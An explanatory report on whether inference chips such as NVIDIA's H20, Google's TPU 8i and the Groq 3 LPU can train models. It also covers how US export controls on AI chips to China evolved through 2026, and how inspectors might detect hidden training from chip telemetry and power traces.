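MatX accepts part of the specialisers' argument about memory. According to Sacra, MatX's chip keeps the weights in SRAM and the KV cache in HBM, so the two don't compete for bandwidth. NVIDIA makes a similar division between LPUs and GPUs, but MatX puts both memories on one chip, which avoids sending data between racks for every layer. Sacra cites no measurements of the chip's speed or cost, so MatX's case still rests on its design, with less evidence than even the SPAD simulation.

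## Can inference chips be used to train models?

An operator may want to train models on its inference chips, perhaps because they sit idle while users sleep or because it cannot buy better chips. Some inference chips can run every step of training, but so slowly that few developers would choose them for it. Others may be unable to run training in practice, but they can still generate text for training models on other chips, because generating text requires no gradients.

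### What training needs

The backward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, like the forward pass, so a chip that can serve a model already has most of the necessary circuits. Training makes further demands:

- **Arithmetic.** Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, and arithmetic speed largely determines how long a run lasts.
- **Number formats.** Gradients vary enormously in size, so chips normally handle them as floating-point numbers, and the optimizer needs wider numbers for its small updates. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, notes that DeepSeek trains in 8-bit floating point. Huawei's Ascend 910C lacks that format, so DeepSeek converts its models to 8-bit integers to run them there.
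- **Memory.** The common recipe takes 16 bytes per weight, plus activations.
- **Links.** Chips have to exchange gradients and partial results at every step.
- **Software.** Every operation needs a working backward version. Ant Group's *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes training on five kinds of accelerator, warns that functions for mixture-of-experts models may be missing or inconsistent on some of them. Small rounding differences between chips can also add up over a long run.

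The table shows whether three chips meet these needs for Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. The model's 389 billion weights, together with their gradients and optimizer data, take up 6.2 TB. It uses 52 billion of the weights per token.

| | NVIDIA H20 | Google TPU 8i | Groq 3 LPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic | 0.148 petaFLOPS (16-bit) | 10.1 petaFLOPS (4-bit) | 1.2 petaFLOPS (8-bit) |
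| Memory | 96 GB HBM | 288 GB HBM | 500 MB SRAM |
| Chips needed to hold 6.2 TB | 65 | 22 | 12,400 |
| Links | 900 GB/s between GPUs | Boardfly, up to 1,024 active chips | Transfers scheduled by the compiler |
| Software | CUDA | JAX and PyTorch | Own compiler, no CUDA |

NVIDIA designed the H20 for China to comply with US export limits at the time. It has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but more memory, equally fast links between GPUs and the same software, so it can run any training job an H100 can, but more slowly.

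TPU 8i also meets the requirements, and Gupta and Mugazambi write that code for Google's previous TPU runs on the new generation. TPU 8i's main limitation is scale, since its pods have 1,024 active chips and a TPU 8t superpod has 9,600.

The LPU has enough computing power for training but very little memory. Holding Hunyuan-Large's weights, gradients and optimizer data would take 49 LPX racks, not counting activations. The racks' ordinary DDR5 memory could store the optimizer data, which training uses only once per step, but the weights and gradients would still fill 12 racks. The compiler would also have to schedule the whole backward pass in advance. None of NVIDIA's three designs for combining LPUs with GPUs includes a backward pass, so training on LPUs remains a theoretical possibility.

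### How long would it take?

The length of a training run is

total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation).

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that training Hunyuan-Large took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, 2,700 H100s would take 38 days to do this much computation, and 2,700 H20s would take 253 days. Matching the H100s' speed would require about 18,000 H20s. If the two chips were equally reliable, the H20 cluster would have 6.7 times as many failures.

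Assuming the same utilisation probably underestimates the H20. Its memory and links supply data to far fewer arithmetic units, so those units should be idle less of the time.

Google's inference chip would do well on a model of this size. If TPU 8i runs 16-bit arithmetic at a quarter of its 4-bit speed, a full pod could train the model in 39 days at 40% utilisation. Larger models would take longer: Cunningham estimates 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training Kimi K3, which would occupy the pod for about nine months. A developer could join several pods, perhaps with the low-communication methods described earlier, but a TPU 8t superpod could finish in just over three weeks on the same assumptions.

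### How much more would it cost?

*Every FLOP Counts* gives hourly costs for five unnamed accelerators. One matches the H20's arithmetic speed and memory and costs 5.64 yuan per hour. Another matches the H100's and costs 27.5 yuan. The H20-like chip costs less per hour but 38% more per unit of peak arithmetic.

Ant Group reports that training its 290-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens costs 6.35 million yuan on the H100-like chip and 5.08 million, or 20% less, on a "lower-specification hardware system" whose chips it doesn't identify. If training takes the usual six operations per active weight per token, the H100-like chip must have run at about 21% of its peak. The H20-like chip would have needed to run at about 36% of its peak to reach the lower cost, which is plausible because its memory is faster relative to its arithmetic. But another chip on the list, which offers 370 teraFLOPS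 for 7 yuan an hour, would have needed only 18%.

These figures suggest that the difference in training cost is far smaller than the sevenfold difference in speed, but they don't prove that H20s are cheaper for training. They also reflect prices in China in early 2025, when the fastest chips were hard to get there.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham infers from Meituan's description that the chips were probably similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B, and estimates that the final training run took about 33 days. These are general accelerators, not inference chips, but the case shows that a developer can make up for slow chips by using more of them and through engineering.

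Cunningham also estimates, from a model, that NVIDIA's GB300 is about three times as fast as Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT at inference but eight to ten times as fast at training. A chip can therefore be competitive for inference but expensive for training, even if its maker sells it for both, as Huawei does.

### Did Tencent train Hunyuan-Large on H20s?

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) makes the best-known claim that a Chinese company trained a leading model on H20s. It says Tencent's published instructions explicitly state that the company trained Hunyuan-Large on these chips.

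The instructions, which the software index Ecosyste.ms has preserved, describe only a test of fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a comparatively small amount of data. Fine-tuning all the weights required at least 32 H20s. Together these have 3.1 TB of HBM, about half of what the 16-byte recipe requires, and the software moved some of the data out of GPU memory. LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only a small set of added weights, required at least eight H20s.

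The LoRA test also shows that a chip can run training and still be too slow to train on large datasets. Each step took about 35 seconds and processed at most eight texts of 2,048 tokens. At that rate, training on a trillion tokens would take 68 years.

Gupta and colleagues also examined Tencent's training code for signs of which GPUs it ran on. The code uses a communication library that works only with NVIDIA GPUs, a 16-bit format that NVIDIA introduced with the A100 generation, and a direct connection between GPUs that NVIDIA reserves for data-centre products. They acknowledge that these features don't narrow the choice further, so the GPUs could be A100s or H100s as well as H20s. Tencent published these scripts to help others fine-tune the model, so they may not reflect the cluster used for the original training.

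The evidence shows that Tencent fine-tuned Hunyuan-Large on H20s, but it is weak evidence that Tencent also pre-trained the model on them. The model's Hugging Face page doesn't list the training hardware, and Tencent also had A100s, which it reported using for an image model earlier in 2024.

In April 2025, IFP used the Hunyuan-Large claim to argue that Tencent had probably built a cluster above the US "supercomputer" threshold. The threshold is 200 petaFLOPS of 32-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet, which IFP equates to about 2,700 H20s. IFP estimates that a smaller cluster would have needed at least four months to train the model at 90% utilisation and up to nine at 40%, but thinks the true minimum is much closer to nine. It contrasts this with DeepSeek, which trained a model of similar size in less than two months.

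This argument assumes that Tencent pre-trained the model on H20s, although IFP notes that the instructions cover only fine-tuning. The estimate also depends on which speed counts as 32-bit. IFP uses 74 teraFLOPS per H20, the speed for TF32, a shortened format. At the ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 teraFLOPS, about 4,500 H20s would stay below the threshold. They would need 67 to 151 days, which matches the range in one of IFP's footnotes. The minimum would then fall from four months to a little over two, which makes a cluster within the limit much more plausible.

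### Reinforcement learning

Inference chips can also do a large part of training without computing gradients. In a common form of reinforcement learning for language models:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, such as a programming task.
2. A program tests the results, or another model scores them.
3. Training chips run forward and backward passes over the attempts and adjust the weights, so that good attempts become more likely and bad ones less likely.
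4. The generating chips receive the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

Only the third step needs gradients. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, which takes 2 operations per weight per token, while the update takes 6. If every attempt is used once, generating them accounts for a quarter of the operations.

Generation takes a larger share of the chips' time than of their arithmetic, because decode leaves most of the arithmetic units idle. Somala, in *Ban the H20* (2025), puts typical utilisation at about 10% in generation and 30–50% in training. At those rates, generation takes 50–63% of the time, or 80–87% if the developer trains on only one attempt in four. Very large batches would lower these shares, because they raise utilisation during decode. Cunningham wrote in 2026 that modern reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating answers, but gave no percentage.

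This makes the H20 much more competitive. Somala reports that its peak output in inference is 20% higher than the H100's. Suppose that generation is 20% faster on H20s, while updates take 6.7 times as long. With H100 training at 40% utilisation, the same number of H20s would take 3.3 times as long for a full round if every attempt is used, and 1.8 times as long if one in four is, compared with 6.7 times as long for pre-training. If H100s do the updates and H20s only do the generation, the H20s have no disadvantage. Their advantage in generation can disappear with DeepSeek's compressed attention, which needs more arithmetic than chips like the H20 can easily supply.

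The two groups of chips also need only a modest connection between them. Sending Hunyuan-Large's weights in 8-bit form takes about 8 seconds over a 50 GB/s link, and the attempts come back as text.

Google offers TPU 8i for this work as well as for serving users. LPUs could help when a round has to wait for its longest attempt. Writing 30,000 tokens takes five minutes at 100 tokens per second but 30 seconds at 1,000. A slower chip running large batches would usually be cheaper for the many shorter attempts.

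Post-training can noticeably improve a model. DeepSeek's V4-Flash update of July 2026 kept the architecture and size of the April version, and Cunningham attributes its gains to additional post-training. Cunningham also estimates that the 16,000 Huawei chips reportedly allocated to DeepSeek could serve its current users and handle much of its post-training, but that would not mean DeepSeek had pre-trained V4 on them. As with Hunyuan-Large, a report that a company used a chip for "training" may refer to only one stage.

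### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for later training. Somala describes a cycle in which a reasoning model writes good solutions, and developers fine-tune a base model on them, then build a stronger reasoning model from the improved base model. Tencent says it used synthetic data to train Hunyuan-Large, so H20s could have contributed to the model by generating that data, even if other chips did all its pre-training.

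In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". If the teacher uses T weights per token and the student S, and the student trains once on each token the teacher writes, the teacher's share of the operations is

2T ÷ (2T + 6S) = T ÷ (T + 3S).

A teacher the size of Hunyuan-Large, with 52 billion active weights, would account for 57% of the operations in training a 13-billion-weight student. The teacher would take up an even larger share of the time, because decode uses the arithmetic units less fully.

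Nobody waits for this text, so an operator can generate it overnight in large batches on chips that serve users during the day. In some distillation, though, the teacher reads existing text and computes probabilities for the next token at each position, and the student learns to match them. The teacher can process the whole text in parallel, as in prefill, so this work needs fast arithmetic and suits the H20 poorly.

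The H20 and TPU 8i can train models, but at a higher cost than training chips. The H20's disadvantage is large in pre-training, smaller in reinforcement learning, and often absent when it only generates text. The LPU is close to being unable to compute gradients, because its memory is tiny and no one has demonstrated training software for it, but it can still generate training data. A chip's memory capacity and software are therefore better guides to whether it can train a model than its maker's label.

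## Do inference chips escape export controls built around training?

US export controls set limits on a chip's measured performance, regardless of how its maker labels it, and a company needs a licence to ship anything above those limits to China. The first limits covered link speed and arithmetic speed, which matter most in training. Limits on memory bandwidth, which matters most in decode, came later and cover only some kinds of memory.

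### Link speed, then arithmetic

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, began to require licences for chips that had both an arithmetic performance score of at least 4,800 and at least 600 GB/s of connections to other chips. A chip below either limit didn't need a licence, so NVIDIA could keep the H100's arithmetic, slow its links and sell the result in China as the H800. According to IFP, the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the US blocked it.

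The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route in October 2023. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains, BIS stopped using link speed and adopted performance density instead. The rule has two measures:

- Total processing performance (TPP) is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800.
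- Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. It stops a maker from selling many small chips that each score low but add up to a powerful system.

A chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. Below those limits, the exporter had to notify BIS before shipping a chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 limits depended on how fast a chip could read its memory.

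### How the H20 fitted under the limits

NVIDIA's H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives

296 × 8 = 2,368,

or 32 points below the grey zone's 2,400. If its die has the same area as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, its performance density is 2.9, just under the other limit of 3.2.

NVIDIA cut the H20's arithmetic speed to 15% of the H100's but gave it more memory (96 GB instead of 80) and more memory bandwidth (4.0 TB/s instead of 3.35). The H20's bandwidth is 1.19 times the H100's, which accounts for IFP's statement that the H20 is 20% faster at inference. IFP took the 20% figure from a SemiAnalysis article of November 2023, before the chip was on general sale, so it is probably based on specifications rather than a benchmark.

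The H20's 20% advantage over the H100 holds only while memory bandwidth is the limit. With 16-bit numbers, the H20 reaches its peak arithmetic speed at 37 FLOP per byte, and the H100 matches that speed at 44. The table is based on the two chips' peak speeds.

| FLOP per byte | Example | H20 speed (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Attention in Llama 3 70B during decode | 1.19 |
| 44 | Weights shared by 44 tokens | 1.00 |
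| 100 | Weights shared by 100 tokens | 0.44 |
| 256 | Attention in DeepSeek-V3 during decode | 0.17 |
| 295 or more | Long prefill, most of training | 0.15 |

The H20 is a good decode chip for small batches and for models with conventional attention, but it is as far behind the H100 in processing long prompts as it is in training.

### The licence requirement of 2025

In April 2025, IFP tried to stop a pending order of about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion, for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. IFP estimated that the order would have more than doubled China's stock of the chip.

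Because the H20 was under the performance limits, IFP relied on the separate ban on supplying chips for Chinese "supercomputers", described in the previous section. To stay below the supercomputer threshold, the three buyers would have had to spread the order over about 500 clusters of fewer than 2,700 chips each. The ban covers only clusters that fit within 41,600 cubic feet, and IFP calculated that one at the threshold would take up about 15,300, including the aisles between racks.

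Shortly after IFP published this, NVIDIA disclosed that the government required a licence for the H20 because of the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. NVIDIA said in its filing that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government thus added memory bandwidth to the controls through a letter to a company, without publishing a threshold.

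The government changed course within months. In July 2025, NVIDIA said officials had assured it that they would grant licences. In August, the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). In December, President Trump said NVIDIA could sell a much stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

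### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that decision into a regulation on 15 January. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to export such chips to China under a presumption of denial. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s.

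The table compares chips from earlier sections with the two ceilings. A chip marked "below both" still has to meet the rule's other conditions.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (TB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Below both |
| Groq 3 LPU | About 9,800 | Close to zero | Below both |
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | Below both |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Below both |
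| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,100 | 4.9 | Below both |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6.0 | Below both |
| Google TPU 8i | 40,400 | 8.6 | Above both |
| NVIDIA Rubin CPX | 80,000 | 2.0 | TPP too high |
| NVIDIA Rubin GPU | 133,000 | 20.5 | Above both |

BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples and seems to have set the ceilings just above the MI325X. Compared with the H20, the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth but can do 6.7 times as much arithmetic per second. The rule therefore mainly relaxed the limit that had held back training. It also does not restrict the chips to inference. One condition forbids cloud providers from passing model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users, which implies that BIS expects customers to train on them.

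The exporter has to certify several things:

- Sales to China won't delay American orders or take up foundry capacity needed for them.
- The combined TPP shipped to China and Macau stays within 50% of what the maker has shipped to American customers of the same product.
- The buyer screens its customers and keeps military users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States has confirmed the specifications. It may test a sample from each batch.

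The policy covers only exports from the United States. Pillsbury, a law firm, points out that chips made abroad must therefore enter the United States before they can go to China. They incur a 25% tariff on entry, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

Lawfare objects that even a 50% cap leaves room for very large sales. The cap is calculated from all American shipments since the product first went on sale, so the limit is much higher for an older chip such as the H200 than for a new chip with almost no shipments.

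### A chip with no DRAM

The Groq 3 LPU shows what the bandwidth ceiling leaves out. What follows is arithmetic, and BIS could classify the chip differently. At 1.23 petaFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, the LPU's TPP is

1,230 × 8 = 9,840.

That is about twice the licensing threshold of 4,800, so NVIDIA could not ship LPUs to China without a licence. It is also less than half the new ceiling of 21,000.

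The LPU, a decode chip, has by far the highest memory speed in the table. It reads its SRAM at 150 TB/s, 23 times the bandwidth ceiling, but the rule counts only traffic between a chip and DRAM. Each LPU's connection to external DRAM carries 12.5 GB/s, so its memory bandwidth under the rule is at most 0.2% of the ceiling. The rule excludes even that traffic if it already counts as link bandwidth.

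Two of the other conditions would be harder to meet. According to the rule's summary, the chip must have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, but NVIDIA presented the Groq 3 LPU two months later. The amended regulations don't repeat that cut-off date and refer only to the number of units the maker has shipped to American customers, so it is unclear how strictly BIS would enforce the date. The volume cap would limit early sales, since NVIDIA would have to ship two racks in the United States for every rack it sent to China. The foundry condition should be easier, because Samsung makes the LPU, while TSMC makes NVIDIA's GPUs.

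BIS could not close the gap simply by counting SRAM bandwidth. All accelerators have SRAM, which is much faster than HBM, so a limit of 6,500 GB/s would cover nearly every chip. SRAM capacity might better separate inference chips from training chips. The LPU has 500 MB and Google's TPU 8i has 384 MB, while TPU 8t, the training chip, has 128 MB.

The gap also matters less than the bandwidth figure suggests, because a buyer would need about 2,000 LPUs to hold a model with a trillion 8-bit weights. Not every SRAM-based chip fits under the ceilings, either. Cerebras's wafer-sized WSE-3 has a TPP of 2 million at its advertised speed, and it would far exceed them even if skipped multiplications accounted for most of that figure.

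### Did NVIDIA plan to sell LPUs in China?

In March 2026, Reuters reported that NVIDIA was preparing Groq chips for the Chinese market and expected to have them available in May (Republic World, *Nvidia Preparing Groq Chips That Can Be Sold in Chinese Market*, 2026). One of its two unnamed sources said the chips could be adapted to work with other systems, and were neither downgraded nor made specifically for China. The ability to adapt them would matter because NVIDIA designed the LPU to work beside Rubin GPUs, which it can't sell in China.

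In August, The Information reported that NVIDIA would begin shipping Groq-based LPUs to China by the end of the year. NVIDIA called the report incorrect. A spokesperson said the company had no LPU sales in China at the time and "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end* adds that Huang had already issued a denial in March.

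The August denial doesn't quite contradict the March report, since Reuters' source also said the chip was not specific to China. NVIDIA's wording doesn't rule out selling a standard LPU there later, but there is no public evidence that it has shipped any to China or applied for a licence.

### The case for controlling inference chips

IFP mainly argues that inference is now part of building a model, because it is used in generating synthetic data and in reinforcement learning. A finished reasoning model also gives better answers when it has more computing power for reasoning. Somala made much the same argument in *Ban the H20*. If this is right, limits only on training speed leave a growing part of AI development unrestricted.

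The argument is strong for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't justify treating the H20 as equal to the H100, which is still far faster at pre-training.

IFP also argued that sales to China leave fewer chips for other customers. NVIDIA could sell every chip it made, so each H20 used manufacturing capacity that could have gone into a stronger chip for an American or allied buyer. The January rule reflects this concern by requiring exporters to certify that their sales won't reduce supply to American customers. The argument applies less to LPUs, which need neither TSMC's capacity nor HBM.

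IFP proposed two ways to close the gap. BIS could control any data-centre chip packaged with restricted HBM, or it could add memory bandwidth to the metrics it already uses, TPP and performance density. BIS adopted a bandwidth limit in January, but set it more than 60% above the H20's bandwidth. The HBM proposal would have covered the H20 but not the LPU, which has no HBM.

### The case for selling them

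The administration's argument is commercial. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former member of Congress, supports this argument with a precedent. In 1998, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. The article predicts the same for AI chips, because customers who have invested in one company's chips and software are hard to win back.

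This argument is less convincing for inference than for training, because running a finished model takes less specialised software than training one, so the customer is less tied to the supplier. DeepSeek already converts its models to run on Huawei chips. Reuters also reported in March that NVIDIA faces much more competition in inference, where Baidu and other Chinese companies make their own chips.

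Townhall supports its argument with Huawei's sales in China, which rose from more than 300,000 accelerators in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026, and blames American controls for giving Huawei the opening. But most of that growth came after the United States had begun to allow H200 sales. Beijing has been restricting imports of the chip to encourage the use of domestic ones, so Washington cannot win customers back from Huawei by granting more licences. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China.

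Huawei's shipments also weaken one of IFP's arguments. In April 2025, IFP expected Huawei's stock of foreign components to be enough for about a million Ascend 910C chips, each with roughly 60% of the H100's inference performance. Huawei is now shipping accelerators at a rate of more than a million a year. That total includes other models, so it doesn't show that IFP was wrong about the 910C. But a ban on American inference chips would now deprive Chinese companies of less than it would have in 2025.

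### Controls on HBM

Chinese chip makers also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. IFP reports that the plan had leaked almost six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to stockpile a year's supply.

The restriction applies to HBM sold as a separate component. HBM already attached to a processor counts as part of that chip, so the H20 order that IFP opposed would have brought about 125 petabytes of it into China:

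1.3 million × 96 GB = 125 million GB.

IFP acknowledges that buyers could not easily remove this memory and attach it to Chinese processors. But buyers could use it for inference without removing it.

The HBM controls may affect Chinese inference chips more than training chips, because decode depends heavily on memory bandwidth. Huawei has responded by developing its own memory for the Ascend 950. A design based on SRAM would avoid HBM, but it would need many large dies, and China's capacity to make advanced dies is also limited.

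### The law in December 2026

The January rule is still in force, but NVIDIA no longer uses it. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and the rules on renting were less clear than those on buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, that exporters need a licence to supply chips to companies headquartered in China, including their foreign branches. But according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules.

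A new rule changed this on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to several data centres linked to work as one. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit can apply to chips already installed abroad if the operator later starts renting them to such customers. Operators who were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

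The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a different exception. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government had never enforced.

The limit of twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% utilisation, they could repeat the pre-training of Tencent's Hunyuan-Large in about four and a half months. The limit applies to both training and inference, but exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

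Because the limit counts only arithmetic, it allows very different amounts of inference on different chips. A customer could rent about 750 H100s with a combined memory bandwidth of 2.5 PB/s, the same number of H200s with 3.6 PB/s, or about 1,220 LPUs with 183 PB/s of SRAM bandwidth. The LPUs would hold only 610 GB, however, which is a little less than DeepSeek-R1 needs at 8 bits. H20s appear to be outside the rule, because it covers chips that BIS lists by TPP and performance density, and the H20 scores too low on both.

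### The bills before Congress

Three bills could soon tighten these rules. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed the combined bill as of 5 December, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, link the push for stricter controls to a scandal that led Huang to step down as NVIDIA's chief executive for 11 days in November.

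The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment. The third, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), deals with the chips themselves. In the version introduced in April, it would require a licence for data-centre chips that meet any one of the following conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800, or a lower TPP with a high enough performance density;
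- a DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s;
- a link bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s;
- a combined DRAM and link bandwidth of 1,700 GB/s.

The H20, with 4,000 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth, would be covered by law for the first time. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the bill's sponsor, says it would write the January rule's controls into law. The April text would go considerably further, cancelling all existing licences for these chips and making BIS refuse new ones until two weeks after the government sends Congress a strategy for competing with China in AI. BIS would then have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice before approving a licence. Eastland writes that the bills have changed little since, and that this one aims to keep chips of the Blackwell class, a generation newer than the H200, out of China for at least 18 months.

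The bill also creates a stricter "restricted" category, which includes any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The Groq 3 LPU would meet both conditions. SRAM bandwidth still wouldn't count, but a future SRAM-based chip with a much lower TPP might need a licence because of its link speed, a criterion BIS dropped in 2023. Such chips depend on fast links to share a model, and NVIDIA gives each LPU about 2.5 TB/s of link bandwidth, more than twice the bill's limit.

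## Can outsiders tell whether a data centre is training or serving models?

Export controls restrict who can buy a chip, but other rules depend on what the owner does with it. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, according to Gradient Flow's *AI Governance at the Crossroads*. A US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP from October 2023 until the government rescinded it in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). By the estimates in earlier sections, Hunyuan-Large is below both thresholds and Kimi K3 lies between them.

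Rahman and Tajdari also describe a proposed international agreement that would restrict or prohibit training above certain thresholds but allow inference. Inspectors could enforce it only if they could tell training from inference on the same chips, even when the operator tries to hide training.

### What an outsider can observe

| Signal | Large training run | Serving | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
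| Traffic between chips | Gradients from thousands of chips at every step | Mostly within groups of tens or hundreds of chips | Some training methods communicate far less |
| Power draw | Rises and falls in unison | Fluctuates irregularly | Batteries can smooth it, and some inference has a rhythm too |
| Length of jobs | Weeks or months | Seconds or minutes per request | The service as a whole never stops, and a training run can pause |
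| Traffic to the outside | Little contact with users | A steady flow of prompts and replies | Overnight generation has no users waiting |
| Chips installed | Usually fast arithmetic and a very large network | Often more memory per unit of arithmetic | Many chips can do both jobs |

The type of chip is weak evidence, since H20s and TPU 8i can both train models. The network is more informative. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the links between accelerators, which could let an inspector verify how many chips work together and, if necessary, limit the number. Recent experiments focus on power use, which an inspector can measure without seeing the model or its data.

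### Tests on single chips

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to recognise training. It was right 98.2% of the time.

They then spent five rounds disguising training workloads and improving the classifier to detect them. In the hardest round, the disguises exploited knowledge of how the classifier worked, and it detected 43–87% of previously unseen ones. When the disguised training ran on several GPUs, it detected at least 99.6%. The multi-GPU tests are more relevant to large models, although they used no more than eight GPUs.

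False alarms would be a problem at scale. The classifier mistook other work for training 3.06% of the time, so in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that only served users, about 300 would be misclassified as training at any moment. The readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so the method needs hardware that protects them from tampering.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200, so they did not have to rely on the operator's software. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

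The clearest sign of training was the optimizer's update, when the chip briefly draws less power, probably because memory bandwidth limits this step. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises, which reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. When trained on the other three disguises, the classifier detected each one at least 99% of the time, except for the one that mixed LoRA training with inference. It detected that one 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, and adding a rule based on the dip in power raised this to at least 98%.

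A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a method that records only the permitted work and flags anything that looks different. On one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

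The method depends on the quality of its reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. An inspector would notice those false alarms, but if the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss training. The test used a single small model, with 168 million weights. A commercial service changes its models and software often, so inspectors would probably need a new recording each time.

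### Measuring a whole building

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose metering the power supply to the whole building, which would avoid fitting a probe to each of 100,000 GPUs. In ordinary training, all the chips calculate and then exchange gradients together, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. This rhythm drifts, for example when one slow chip delays the rest, and their detector tracks the drift. Given five minutes of data with at least two readings a second, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

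Only one of the eight tested ways of hiding training worked well. In its strongest form, it hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but over a full day the detector still caught 87% of the disguised training runs. In a small experiment, the disguised training needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

However, all the power traces came from a simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues have not checked its inference part against real measurements. The detector also responds to rhythm in power use, and large offline inference jobs or a group of machines running only prefill can have a rhythm similar to that of training. Batteries between the chips and the meter could flatten the signal, and an operator may install them anyway to protect the power grid.

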